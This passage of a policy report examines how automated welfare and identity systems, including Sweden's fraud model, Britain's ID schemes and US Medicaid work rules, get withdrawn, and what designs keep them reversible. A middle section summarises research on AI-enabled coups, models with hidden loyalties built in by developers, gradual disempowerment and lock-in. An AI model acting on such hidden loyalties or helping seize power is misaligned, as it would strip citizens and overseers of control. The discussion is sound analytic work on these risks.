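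This time the criticism led the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, to open an inquiry in June 2025. The agency using the model switched it off during the inquiry. On 18 November, IMY announced that it was closing the case because the model was no longer in use and so no longer posed a risk.

It is hard to say how much the journalists or the regulator influenced the agency's decision to stop using the model. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had done so to assess whether the model complied with the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for AI that public authorities use to decide on benefits. It added that it had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now report when their staff are absent. The journalists, the regulator and the Act probably all contributed, and the employers' data made it easier for the agency to do without the model.

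Those data are also a better basis for a check than a risk score is, because the benefit depends on whether a parent stayed home from work, and an employer's record is direct evidence of that.

IMY closed the case early, so it never ruled on whether the model had been lawful. That spared the agency a long dispute, but parents whom the model had wrongly selected got no finding they could use to seek redress. The agency has said only that it does not "currently" plan to resume this particular risk profile, so it could introduce a different one.

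### Britain's identity cards

Tony Blair's Labour government passed a law in 2006 to create identity cards and a national register of personal details and fingerprints. British citizens could first buy a card in late 2009, in Greater Manchester, for £30. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both promised to scrap the scheme, formed a coalition after the May 2010 election. Parliament abolished the cards that December. They stopped being valid in January 2011, and officials destroyed the register the following month.

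Only about 15,000 people had a card, and they did not get their money back. The government expected to save £86 million over four years, after the cost of cancelling contracts. Few services relied on the cards, so holders could go back to using a passport or driving licence.

The scheme for citizens ended before it had reached many of them, but the coalition kept a separate law that had required many foreign residents to have a biometric card since 2008. Officials used these cards, and employers and landlords came to rely on them. The government later replaced the cards with a fully digital immigration status called an eVisa. A foreign worker with an eVisa now has to prove her right to work through a government website.

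### The digital ID that Britain never launched

In September 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a UK-wide digital identity by 2029. People would have needed it to prove their right to work, which he said would help to stop illegal employment. Nearly three million people signed a petition against the plan, the second-largest on parliament's website, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement to use the new identity for work.

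Andy Burnham cancelled the rest in July 2026, two days before he replaced Starmer. He had won the leadership of their party, without a general election, at a time when high energy and food prices had helped make Starmer very unpopular. A spokesperson said the money and time would go to more pressing needs, such as the cost of living (New Vision, *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme*, 2026).

The January change probably made the scheme easier to cancel. An optional ID does little to stop an employer who is willing to hire people illegally, so the scheme had already lost much of its stated purpose. It was also expected to cost an estimated £1.8 billion over three years. The new government said it would use the savings to cut tax on household electricity bills, but SC Media notes doubts about whether the funding was ever fully allocated. If it was not, cancelling the scheme freed less money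 than the estimate suggests.

Most of the systems for checking people's identity are still in place. Every employer must still check that new staff have the right to work, and can do so digitally. People still use GOV.UK One Login, a single account for signing in to government services. Private companies can also verify people's identity if they are certified as meeting official standards. McConvey (2026), in *Interoperability, adoption now critical questions facing UK digital identity effort*, described both the standards and the certified providers as working two months after the cancellation. That same September, Burt (2026), in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, reported that certified private verification was close to becoming mandatory, while lawmakers were still debating the design of a government wallet.

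Britain cancelled a new way of proving the right to work but kept the rule that people must prove it. This may make little difference to someone without a passport, who still has to pass an employer's check. If more of these checks move to private companies, she could lose a job because of a company's mistake.

Digital wallets came up again at the summit between Britain and the European Union on 20 November 2026, where leaders said they could be covered by a "digital partnership" planned for 2027, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). The details are not settled, and the two sides did not conclude an agreement on digital identity at the summit. The three agreements listed in the House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026) deal with food standards, emissions trading and a youth scheme. The partnership might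 only help each side's services read the other's credentials, which would not require Britain to revive a national scheme.

### The reversals compared

The table lists these four cases with three from earlier sections: MiDAS in Michigan, Robodebt, and the pause in Australia's penalties for job seekers. It gives the time from the event that led to the reversal until the system, or the disputed part of it, stopped.

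| System | What forced the reversal | How far it had got | Time to stop | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | A lawsuit by civil society groups | Five local projects after the 2014 law | 22 months from the summons to the ruling | Data sharing and neighbourhood profiling |
| Fraud model, Sweden | Journalists, a regulator and a new EU law | In use since 2013 | A year at most from the published investigation | The benefit, with checks against employers' records |
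| Identity cards, Britain | A general election | About 15,000 cards | Eight months from the election | Biometric cards for foreign residents |
| Digital ID, Britain | Public opposition, cost and a new prime minister | Never launched | Ten months from the announcement | Right-to-work checks, One Login and private verification |
| MiDAS accusations, Michigan | Federal pressure, a lawsuit and the press | About 40,000 people accused | About a year from the first critical rulings | The rest of the software, until 2026 |
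| Robodebt, Australia | Court cases | About 470,000 debts to refund | More than two years from the first tribunal rulings | Debt recovery based on better evidence of income |
| Job seeker cancellations, Australia | A warning from outside lawyers | 964 people affected | About ten months from the warning | Other suspensions; some cancellations have resumed |

Politicians could withdraw systems most easily. Burnham's spokesperson could end a scheme with a statement, while the groups that challenged SyRI had to spend almost two years in court. But a later government can undo a political decision just as easily. Britain abolished one identity scheme in 2011 and announced another in 2025. A ruling based on human rights is harder to reverse because a new law would have to pass the same test, though the Dutch agencies had less need for a new law when they could use other methods.

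The time taken to stop a system also leaves out most of the delay. Sweden's model ran for eleven years before the journalists published their findings, and for six years after the inspectorate's warning.

### Whether early withdrawal was cheaper

If a system becomes harder to withdraw as more services depend on it, governments should find it easiest to withdraw one early. The two British schemes fit this well, since no service used the digital ID and very few required the cards.

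Robodebt also supports early withdrawal, but for another reason. A system that wrongly takes people's money gets more expensive to reverse every month, even if no other service connects to it. The government could stop the averaging without rebuilding other services, but repairing the damage cost about A$1.3 billion in refunds and the two settlements. The job seeker cancellations used equally faulty software, but by December 2025 compensation had cost less than A$1 million, mainly because they affected 964 people rather than hundreds of thousands.

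Sweden's case shows that an old system can be easy to drop. The model had been running for twelve years, but it was used only to select people for investigation, and the agency could pay parents without it. Employers' records then replaced the model for much of this work. A system's age therefore seems to matter less than whether the service can continue without it.

The parts of a system that people depend on are more likely to survive. Michigan dropped MiDAS's automatic accusations but kept the software it needed to handle claims. Britain dropped the cards that citizens rarely used and kept the ones that employers relied on. An agency may therefore be able to remove a harmful function long before it can replace the whole system.

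This is weak evidence for a general rule. Nobody has counted how many services depended on each system, and the governments have not published comparable figures for the cost of stopping them. In Britain, public hostility may explain both why few services depended on the scheme and why it was cancelled. An unpopular scheme attracts few users, so few services come to depend on it, and its unpopularity also gives politicians a separate reason to cancel it.

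Seven cases from five wealthy democracies are also a small and unusual sample. They are well known because someone sued, leaked, investigated or campaigned, and an agency that quietly stops using a bad model may leave no public record. The table leaves out challenges that failed or only partly succeeded, such as those to Aadhaar in India and to Britain's model for benefit advances. Without a count of those challenges, nobody can say how often a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation gets a system withdrawn.

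## What more capable AI changes

Most of the systems described so far compare records, apply a fixed rule or calculate a score. Staff have still had to read letters and question claimants, which has limited how many conditions a government can afford to enforce. Large language models can now do much of this work. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, could open a claimant's file, send them questions, read their replies and update their record.

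### What agencies already do

So far, agencies have mostly used language models to help staff with cases and left the decisions to people. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to pick out, from the thousands of letters it receives each day, those from people who may need urgent help. Nevada's unemployment agency agreed in 2024 to pay Google for a system that drafts rulings from transcripts of appeal hearings, which a human referee then checks. In late 2025 the US tax authority began introducing AI agents in several offices, including the one that handles appeals, but left final decisions to staff.

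In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as nerve stimulator implants. Any decision to refuse must be made by a clinician, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work, so they have a financial reason to refuse.

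Agencies have published few error rates for such tools, and the available figures should be read with caution. In 2025 Canada's auditor general asked the tax agency's chatbot six questions, and it answered two correctly. Six questions are too few for a reliable error rate, and the agency's phone staff did worse, correctly answering only 17 per cent of general questions about personal tax. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut short their nursing care. They put its error rate at 90 per cent because that share of appealed refusals was overturned. But few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage.

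### When checking costs almost nothing

An agency that looks only at its own budget will check a claim if the check costs less than it is likely to save. In an invented example, a check catches 90 per cent of overpaid claims, wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct ones, and saves €500 for each overpayment it catches. A caseworker's check costs €60 and a language model's costs €1.

| Share of claims overpaid | Average saving per claim checked | Cost if nobody reviews the flags | Cost if a caseworker reviews every flag | Share of flags that are correct |
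|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | €18.00 | €1.00 | €4.31 | 65 per cent |
| 0.3 per cent | €1.35 | €1.00 | €2.36 | 12 per cent |

At €60 a claim, the agency would not check either group. At €1, it can afford to check the first group and have a caseworker review every flag. The second group is worrying because checking it saves money only if nobody reviews the flags, and 88 per cent of them are wrong. The budget also leaves out the time claimants spend answering, and any money wrongly withheld from them would look like a further saving.

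Cheap checks can also run more often, and small error rates then add up. If each check wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest claimants at random, a yearly check wrongly flags 5,000 in a million. A monthly check would wrongly flag about 58,000 of them at least once in the year, and a weekly check about 229,000. To keep the yearly figure at 5,000, each weekly check could wrongly flag only about one honest claimant in 10,000. In practice, the same people tend to be flagged repeatedly, so the errors would affect fewer people, but affect them more often.

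Governments are already moving towards more frequent checks, with or without language models. A British law passed in December 2025 lets DWP require banks to look for signs that customers on some means-tested benefits have more savings than the rules allow. A 2025 American law requires many adults on Medicaid, the health cover for people on low incomes, to show that they work or do another approved activity for 80 hours a month. The requirement is due to start in January 2027, and the law also makes states recheck these adults every six months instead of every year.

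Arkansas tried a similar work rule in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost their cover within months. Researchers estimated that more than 95 per cent of the people subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt. Many of them lost cover because they hadn't reported their hours. A model that found their wages in existing records could have spared them the reporting, so cheaper checking might have helped there. Frequent checks can also catch a change of income before it builds into a large debt. Much depends on whether the agency uses the savings to review each flag before it stops a payment.

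### Officials who can refuse

Governments need people to carry out unlawful orders, and police and soldiers can refuse. Officials also interpret the law as they apply it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this reliance on people is one reason states have stayed at least partly responsive to their citizens. Governments still have good reasons to replace officials with AI, which works without breaks, applies policy consistently and may cost less in the long run. AI also doesn't take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which would appeal to a government that wants more control.

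Officials in a benefit office usually resist orders quietly, by accepting a late form, leaving a doubtful case at the bottom of the pile, or telling a journalist what is going on. Suppose a minister secretly orders an agency to stop paying people who joined a protest. If 500 caseworkers have to carry out the order and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 99 per cent. If ten engineers can do the same job by loading a list of names, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real officials influence one another, but the chance of exposure clearly depends on how many people must cooperate.

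The history of welfare systems suggests that reporting a problem often isn't enough to stop it. Robodebt went ahead despite the government lawyers' warning. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department that ran it, told senior managers that it was raising debts people did not owe, but the scheme continued for more than two years. Her evidence later helped the royal commission establish what managers had known, which a log of the software's calculations could not have shown.

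Officials also misuse their discretion. Bovens and Zouridis record that, before computers took over Dutch student grants, officials gave some women less because they could sew their own clothes. A sympathetic caseworker can accept a late form, but one who dislikes immigrants can just as easily lose it. Replacing caseworkers with software removes some prejudice and some mercy, and which effect is larger will vary between offices.

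More capable AI could also restore some capacity to refuse unlawful instructions. Robodebt's software could only average annual income over 26 fortnights, but a language model can read the Act, recognise that an instruction conflicts with it and refuse to proceed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A similar safeguard for benefits would depend on how the supplier trained the model and whether the agency could switch the safeguard off. Copies of one model might also all make the same mistake about what is lawful, which hundreds of caseworkers would not do.

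### Coups, disempowerment and lock-in

The wider arguments are forecasts about AI that could replace most human work, and some apply to ordinary administration better than others. Davidson and colleagues, who are concerned with a small group taking over a state, identify three dangers: AI workers loyal only to a leader, hidden loyalties that a developer has built into a model, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. A benefit agency would be of little use in staging a coup, but it could help a government that had already seized power, because cutting off an opponent's income takes less force than arresting him.

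Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require anyone to conspire. If AI companies came to provide most tax revenue, governments would have less reason to please workers, much as "rentier" states funded by oil can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. The harshest automated checks have fallen on benefit claimants, who pay relatively little tax. This fits the argument, but a simpler explanation is that governments check claimants because they are paying them.

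If AI puts many people out of work, the state could support them with taxes on AI companies. This would solve an economic problem, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would depend much less on them. A condition on that payment would affect far more people than today's benefit rules do. Whether this happens depends on how much work AI replaces and on what people own, and no one can predict either with much confidence.

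Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider how long an institution could keep the same goals. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has three steps:

- Computers can store a detailed set of values without errors, in many places at once.
- AI workers could keep following those values. If some drifted, the institution could restart them from an earlier version or let many copies vote on what the values require.
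- An institution with unrivalled economic and military power could stop anyone from interfering, so it might last for millions of years.

They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. The third step doesn't describe a benefit agency, which answers to a parliament and courts and depends on suppliers, but the first two come closer. Australia's software kept the old job seeker penalty in place for more than two years after parliament changed the law. An agency that regularly restarted its AI workers from an approved version would also stop officials' practice from gradually adapting an old rule to new circumstances.

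Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. The realistic danger for ordinary services is closer to this than to a lock-in lasting a million years. A minister could still change a rule quickly, but the caseworkers, local offices and suppliers who once softened it could no longer do so. Software that follows rules faithfully would also apply good rules just as reliably, such as a right to keep receiving payments during an appeal.

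In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a sociological objection. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for including only feedback that makes the risk worse, so that in their accounts society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret a new technology, organise against it and sometimes force a change of direction. The petition against Britain's digital identity and the lawsuit against SyRI support him. But Jedlička also counts path dependence and lock-in among the forces that shape the outcome. Opposition can be slow, as it was to Sweden's fraud model, and people can't organise against a system they don't know about.

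A less familiar risk may arise when agents from several offices deal with one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) develops a welfare scenario, so far hypothetical, called implicit social scoring. The paper focuses on behaviour that arises from the interaction and can't be explained by any single agent. To take an invented case, a housing agent records that a tenant replies slowly, a benefits agent requests more evidence from her because of that note, and a job centre's agent treats the extra request as a warning. The tenant now has something like a bad score, but nobody designed it and there is no list she could ask to be removed from.

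### AI on the claimant's side

The software that finds overpayments can also find people who are getting too little. Policy in Practice, a British consultancy that sells tools for this purpose, estimated in 2025 that about £24 billion in benefits and other support goes unclaimed each year. An agency could search for these people with the records it already uses to detect fraud, but DWP's housing benefit model looks for people who are paid too much.

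AI could also help after a mistake. A language model could have read New Zealand's 51,000 client files in days and passed the likely cases to staff. It could also have processed the paper forms on time, so fewer people would have lost a payment. It would not have restored the pensioners' winter supplement, because the fault there was in the law.

Appeals may change the most, because few people make them. In 2023 private insurers running Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for treatment, in whole or in part. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals and won nearly 82 per cent of the appeals. If the other refusals had also been appealed, more than a million of those appeals would have succeeded even at half that success rate. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance now draft appeal letters from the refusal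 notice and the patient's records.

If AI makes appeals easier to write, people will also file more weak ones. If an office that can hear 1,000 cases a month starts to receive 3,000, its queue grows by 2,000 every month, and people with no income wait longer. The office might then use AI to reject appeals quickly. An appeal written with AI can also cite a legal precedent that the model invented, which could damage a good case. If many more appeals succeeded, an agency would at least have a reason to correct the fault behind them, because each one would take up staff time.

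Capable coding models should make old systems cheaper to leave. In the invented example used earlier to explain entrenchment, withdrawal stopped being worth the cost in the fourth year. If AI halves both the fixed cost of leaving and the cost for each dependent service, withdrawal is still worth the cost in the fifth year. But AI also makes it easier to connect new services. If two join each year instead of one, withdrawal stops being worth even the halved cost in the fifth year, so most of the gain is lost.

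Rewriting benefit software quickly is risky. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that a US government cost-cutting team planned to move the Social Security Administration's software out of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, within months. A mistake could have interrupted pensions for millions of people. Even a perfect translation copies any rule that was already out of date, so programmers have to compare the new code with the law as well as with the old code. In 2025, Georgetown University researchers tested language models on turning American benefit rules into code. They found that the models could help, but experts still had to supply missing knowledge and check the results.

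### Forged documents and the demand for stricter checks

In *Protecting the Safety Net*, Talcove (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that criminals also use AI to produce realistic documents, adjust the stories in their applications and respond when an agency changes its system. Automated tools let them submit thousands of applications in minutes, often from abroad. Because agencies rarely recover stolen money, he wants them to verify identity before paying and to monitor claims continuously.

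Talcove runs LexisNexis Special Services, which sells identity checks to governments, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He is still right that forgery has become easier. He also makes a fair point that agencies that can't tell where the risk lies tend to add paperwork and delays for every claimant. But he describes what criminals can do with AI without estimating how much they steal that way.

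A match needs a second look because it doesn't prove fraud. He reports that a federal agency found more than 3.2 million people receiving Medicaid in more than one state, and calls much of this fraud and all of it waste. But someone who moves from Ohio to Texas and signs up there may still be enrolled in Ohio because neither she nor the state cancelled her old cover. Ohio may waste money on her insurance, but she has not necessarily lied or gained anything. If software stopped her cover in both states, she would lose health care because of an administrative error.

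Forgery weakens checks that rely on scanned documents, so asking honest people for more scans would achieve little. An agency would do better to get facts from their source, such as wages from an employer. This can mean less work for the claimant, though it gives the agency more data about her. The agency could also accept digitally signed credentials, which a criminal can't forge by making a convincing picture. These are only as secure as their cryptography, and AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography too.

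### Why identity and payment systems need replaceable cryptography

On 5 December 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies had told the US government, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

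They did not name any affected algorithm and are not publishing their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether a particular identity card, wallet or payment system is exposed. According to the statement, the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move to it in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

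A digital credential is safe only while nobody can work out the issuer's secret key from the public one. Anyone who could do so could sign a false disability certificate that every office would accept. The issuer would then have to stop trusting all credentials signed that way, including those of honest people, and issue new ones. A country that can replace 50,000 chip cards a day would need 400 days to replace 20 million. Payment systems face a similar problem, because a forged signature could approve a transfer the customer never made.

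Someone can also store encrypted messages now and read them once a method of decrypting them exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting such messages, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A claimant's medical evidence may still be sensitive in 20 years, and changing the algorithm later would not protect copies already taken.

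The NSA's advice of 2 December was for national security systems, but much of it applies equally to a welfare agency. The NSA asks organisations to list where they use public-key cryptography and deal with equipment they can't update. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA stressed that being able to replace cryptography, which the industry calls crypto-agility, matters as much as the cryptography's strength, because systems bought now may rely on the same methods for years. Companies that sell crypto-agility have a commercial interest in the warning and welcomed it.

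Moving to the new standards once will not be enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how a model greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The model also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. In the week of the NSA's advice, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. Otto reports that this research found no practical break but left the company "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

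The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, argued that AI has become good at breaking codes just as the world is changing its algorithms anyway. That timing helps, because weaknesses found now can still influence which replacements governments choose. Green wrote before the December announcement, and he acknowledged that AI might undermine all the mathematical problems the new algorithms rely on.

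A government that can't replace its cryptography might have to choose between accepting forged credentials and shutting out everyone who holds a real one. Phone wallets are easier to update than plastic cards, but only if the phone can run the new software. People with old phones would have to buy new ones or prove who they are in some other way, while many others were trying to do the same.

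## Technical designs that keep decisions and systems reversible

Replaceable cryptography is one of several design features that let officials undo what a conditional access system does. The table lists others and where governments or companies already use them.

| Design | What it makes easier to reverse | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paying during a dispute | A decision | Some American benefits, for people who appeal in time |
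| Run a check without its consequence | A rule, before it does harm | Optional for American states from January 2027 |
| Number each version of a rule and log every decision | A rule, and all the decisions made under it | Dated rules and secure logs exist; automatic correction of benefits is mostly a proposal |
| Reveal only the facts a service needs | A system, by limiting new uses | Driving licences on phones; unlinkable versions on a small scale |
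| Download a list of cancelled credentials | A decision | Websites; identity wallets are adopting it |
| Give each sector its own identifier | A system's links to other services | Austria |
| Make flags expire | A decision | Some credit records and bank payments; mostly a proposal for benefits |
| Practise the fallback route | A whole system | Hospitals; mostly a proposal for benefits |

### Continued payment during a dispute

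Software can keep paying a claimant while she disputes a flag. It marks her claim as disputed and, until an official has decided, blocks any instruction to stop payment. Dedyaev describes appeals as the only built-in way for a welfare system to reverse itself, and people without savings can hardly appeal if their money stops first.

Let *p* be the chance that the flag is wrong, *H* the harm of wrongly stopping a payment, and *L* the loss from paying an ineligible person until the dispute ends. Stopping disputed payments does an average harm of *p* × *H* per case, while continuing them loses an average of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Continued payment is therefore better when

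*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If two-thirds of the flags are wrong, roughly the rate in Britain's housing benefit reviews, this becomes *H* > *L*/2. The agency should then keep paying if a wrongful stop does more than half as much damage as a wrongful payment.

In an invented example, 300 people dispute flags on a benefit of €150 a week, and each dispute takes eight weeks. The flags are wrong for 200 of them and right for 100. If the agency keeps paying during the disputes, it spends €120,000 on the 100 people who were rightly flagged (€1,200 each). If it stops paying, the 200 wrongly flagged claimants lose the same amount if each suffers €600 of harm. That harm includes loan interest, late fees and more serious losses, but not the missed payments themselves, provided the agency later repays them. If one family in 20 loses its home, at a cost of €15,000, the average loss from that alone is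 €750 a family.

The answer changes when most flags are right:

| Chance that the flag is wrong | Harm above which the agency should keep paying, if *L* is €1,200 |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €133 |
| 67 per cent | €600 |
| 50 per cent | €1,200 |
| 20 per cent | €4,800 |
| 5 per cent | €22,800 |

The last row could describe a batch of new claims that a gang has filed with stolen identities. An agency has good reason to hold those payments, especially since it would never recover the money once paid.

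The relevant *p* is the share of objectors who were wrongly flagged, so it depends on who objects. If all 200 honest claimants in the example object but only 20 of the 100 ineligible ones do, *p* is 91 per cent. A promise of continued payment would tempt more ineligible people to object, and if all 100 did, *p* would drop to two-thirds. If 100 of the honest claimants were also too ill or frightened to reply, it would drop to half. Those 100 would still lose their income, because this design helps only people who object.

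America's Medicaid programme already works roughly this way. A member who asks for a hearing before a planned cut takes effect generally keeps her cover until the decision, but the state may try to recover the cost if she loses. This reduces the state's loss, but the prospect of debt may also deter people with good cases. Backlogs are another weak point. If the software marks a claim as disputed only when someone opens the claimant's letter, a ministry as far behind as New Zealand's would stop the payment before anyone had read it.

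### Running a check without its consequence

An agency can test everyone against a new condition and record whom the software would have cut off, without actually cutting anyone off. This reveals mistakes before they harm anyone. The largest trial of this kind starts in January 2027, when American states begin to apply the Medicaid work requirement.

The requirement binds 44 states, counting Washington DC, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*. It mainly applies to the nearly 20 million adults who qualify through the programme's expansion to more people on low incomes. On 13 November 2026, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) offered states a "hold harmless" period that runs to 30 June 2027. A state that takes it up must still assess whether each person meets the requirement or is exempt, but will not reject or remove anyone solely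 for failing to meet it.

CMS said states could use the delay to improve their systems, train staff and learn from the first months. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, links the delay to states' complaints about the January date. *Trump administration delays Medicaid work requirements by six months* (Nather and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that officials had warned they were not ready.

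CMS did not issue the rules until 1 June 2026. By then, Arizona's Medicaid agency had been preparing for nearly a year, according to its declaration in *Massachusetts v. Oz* (2026). On 29 October the judge in that case struck down the definition of "medical frailty", which determines who is too ill for the requirement to apply. States then had two months to adjust.

Frailty is difficult to detect automatically. Most states planned to look for it in Medicaid claims, the records of treatment that the programme has paid for. A man who first applies after a cancer diagnosis has no such records, so the software would treat him as healthy. Officials interviewed for KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions* expected this gap for new applicants, and probably again at their first renewal. States also had little time to connect other databases. In ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over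 new work requirements* (2026), Anna Sever of Conduent, a contractor that helps run several states' Medicaid systems, said many states were prepared but some were relying on decades-old computer systems.

States have until 11 December to choose whether to delay enforcing Medicaid work requirements. About a dozen had said by late November that they would. California and Connecticut were among the first four (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). Connecticut will start the checks on 1 January, but until July, nobody there will lose cover for failing them (Golvala, 2026, *CT delays Medicaid losses from work requirements until July 2027*). Wisconsin joined on 3 December (Office of Governor Tony Evers, 2026, *Gov. Evers to Protect Healthcare Coverage for Thousands of Wisconsinites*). Kentucky's governor wants to do the same, but state law may prevent him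 (Goodman, 2026, *Kentucky to delay Medicaid work requirements. State law may conflict*). Iowa declined and planned to begin on 1 December.

Nebraska began enforcing Medicaid work rules eight months before the federal deadline, and enrollees lost coverage from the start. CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid* attributes the losses there to paperwork, and Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes a cancer patient who learned that he had lost his coverage. The federal law also tightened work rules for food assistance, and the number of recipients fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. ABC News reports that Arizona lost about half of its recipients, which state officials blamed on their own difficulties in applying the new rules.

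A trial is most useful if the state investigates the people who would have lost cover. For example, a state might process 100,000 renewals and find that its software would have ended cover for 15,000 people. Staff might then telephone 500 of them, chosen at random, and find that 350 work enough hours or are exempt. This would suggest that about 70 per cent of the 15,000, or 10,500 people, would have lost their cover wrongly, give or take about four percentage points. The state could also see which records were missing and fix the links to those records first. The trial might overstate the problem, because people have less reason to answer a letter when nothing depends on it.

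CMS encourages this kind of testing, including tests of how systems handle missing or conflicting information. But its announcement sets no maximum error rate that a state must meet before it starts removing people. A state could learn in May that most of its flags are wrong and still begin removals in July.

The letters can also do damage even when the decisions are harmless. In *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement*, CBPP, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the requirement, warns that states probably can't rewrite their notices in time. Someone who reads that she must prove 80 hours of work may not apply. Australia made this mistake when it kept threatening job seekers with cancellations it had already paused. CBPP suggests adding a cover sheet explaining that people can keep their coverage for now, whatever the notice says. It would have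 preferred a full delay, with no questions about the requirement. That would have spared people the paperwork, but states would have learned much less about their software.

The trial's main drawback is that people who don't qualify get six months of cover, but it keeps the rule easy to abandon. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes, although President Trump could veto a repeal. If a repeal passed before July, Connecticut would have nobody to reinstate, whereas Nebraska would have to find everyone who had lost cover since it began applying the rule.

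### Versioned rules and decision logs

Those people are easy to find only if the software has kept the right records. Under version control, programmers save each change to a rule as a new numbered version instead of overwriting the old one. Each version includes the date from which it applies and the section of law behind it. A decision log records which version and which facts produced each result.

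Take an invented benefit that stops when a household's monthly income exceeds €1,500. Version 7 of the income rule goes live on 1 March, and by mistake it counts a yearly tax refund as income for a single month. One entry in the log reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 April |
| Rule | Income test, version 7 |
| Facts used | Wages €900; tax refund €1,400 |
| Result | Income €2,300; payment stopped |
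| Result sent to | School meals office |

On 30 June a caseworker notices the mistake. Programmers write version 8, which spreads the refund over 12 months, and the agency corrects the old decisions in bulk:

1. It searches the log for every decision made under version 7 and finds 80,000.
2. It keeps those in which the facts included a tax refund, which leaves 6,200.
3. It runs these through version 8 with the same facts. In 4,100 cases the result changes. The household in the table has an income of €1,017 and should have been paid all along.
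4. It calculates what each of the 4,100 households missed, pays them, and writes to tell them why.
5. It sends the corrected result to every office that received the wrong one, so that the children get their school meals back.

None of the households has to appeal or even know that something went wrong. Staff should read a sample of the 4,100 before the money goes out, and a sample of the 2,100 whose results didn't change, in case version 8 has its own fault. Returning to version 6 would have stopped new errors within minutes, but someone would still have had to repair the earlier decisions.

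Recording the section of law behind each rule also helps when parliament amends that section, because the agency can list every rule that depends on it and check whether each needs a new version. In Australia, such a list would have alerted a programmer to the job seeker penalty in April 2022. Someone would still have had to judge whether the rule needed changing, and DEWR believed that the amendment changed nothing.

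Bulk correction works best for arithmetic errors. The log holds only the facts that the software used, so officials can't use it to decide a case that depends on something nobody asked about. A search could have found all 964 Australian job seekers at once, but rerunning the rule could not have shown which of them an official would have spared. The agency would have had to investigate each case or pay everyone. With models that learn from data, the agency must keep the old model as well as the old facts. If the agency rents a language model and the supplier later withdraws it, nobody can repeat the original test.

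Logs take up little storage, but they are sensitive. A complete record of every household's income and every decision about that household would attract thieves, and other departments would want to use it. The agency also has to keep the entries for as long as it might pursue a debt, or claimants will struggle to contest the debt, as Australians did when they were asked for old payslips.

Hashes can expose changes that officials might make to a log to hide a mistake. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the text produces a different string. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, editing an old entry changes every later hash. An outside body that holds a copy of the latest hash can then detect the edit. Estonia has protected several state registers with linked hashes since 2012.

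OpenFisca, free software that began in the French government in 2011, stores tax and benefit rules with the dates they applied, so it can work out what someone was due under the law of a past year. Governments have used it mostly for online calculators and policy studies, not to make binding decisions. China's central bank came closer to the full procedure when it hid small repaid debts from millions of credit records without waiting for applications. Those records were accurate, however, and the bank was granting leniency rather than correcting errors.

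### Revealing less with salted hashes

Hashes also let someone show part of a credential and hide the rest, which engineers call selective disclosure. A woman whose licence carries her name, address and date of birth can prove to a bar that she is over 18 and reveal nothing else:

1. For each fact on the licence, the issuing agency picks a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the fact and the salt together.
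2. The agency signs the list of hashes and sends it to her phone, along with the facts and their salts.
3. At the bar, her phone hands over the signed list, the fact "over 18" and the salt for that fact.
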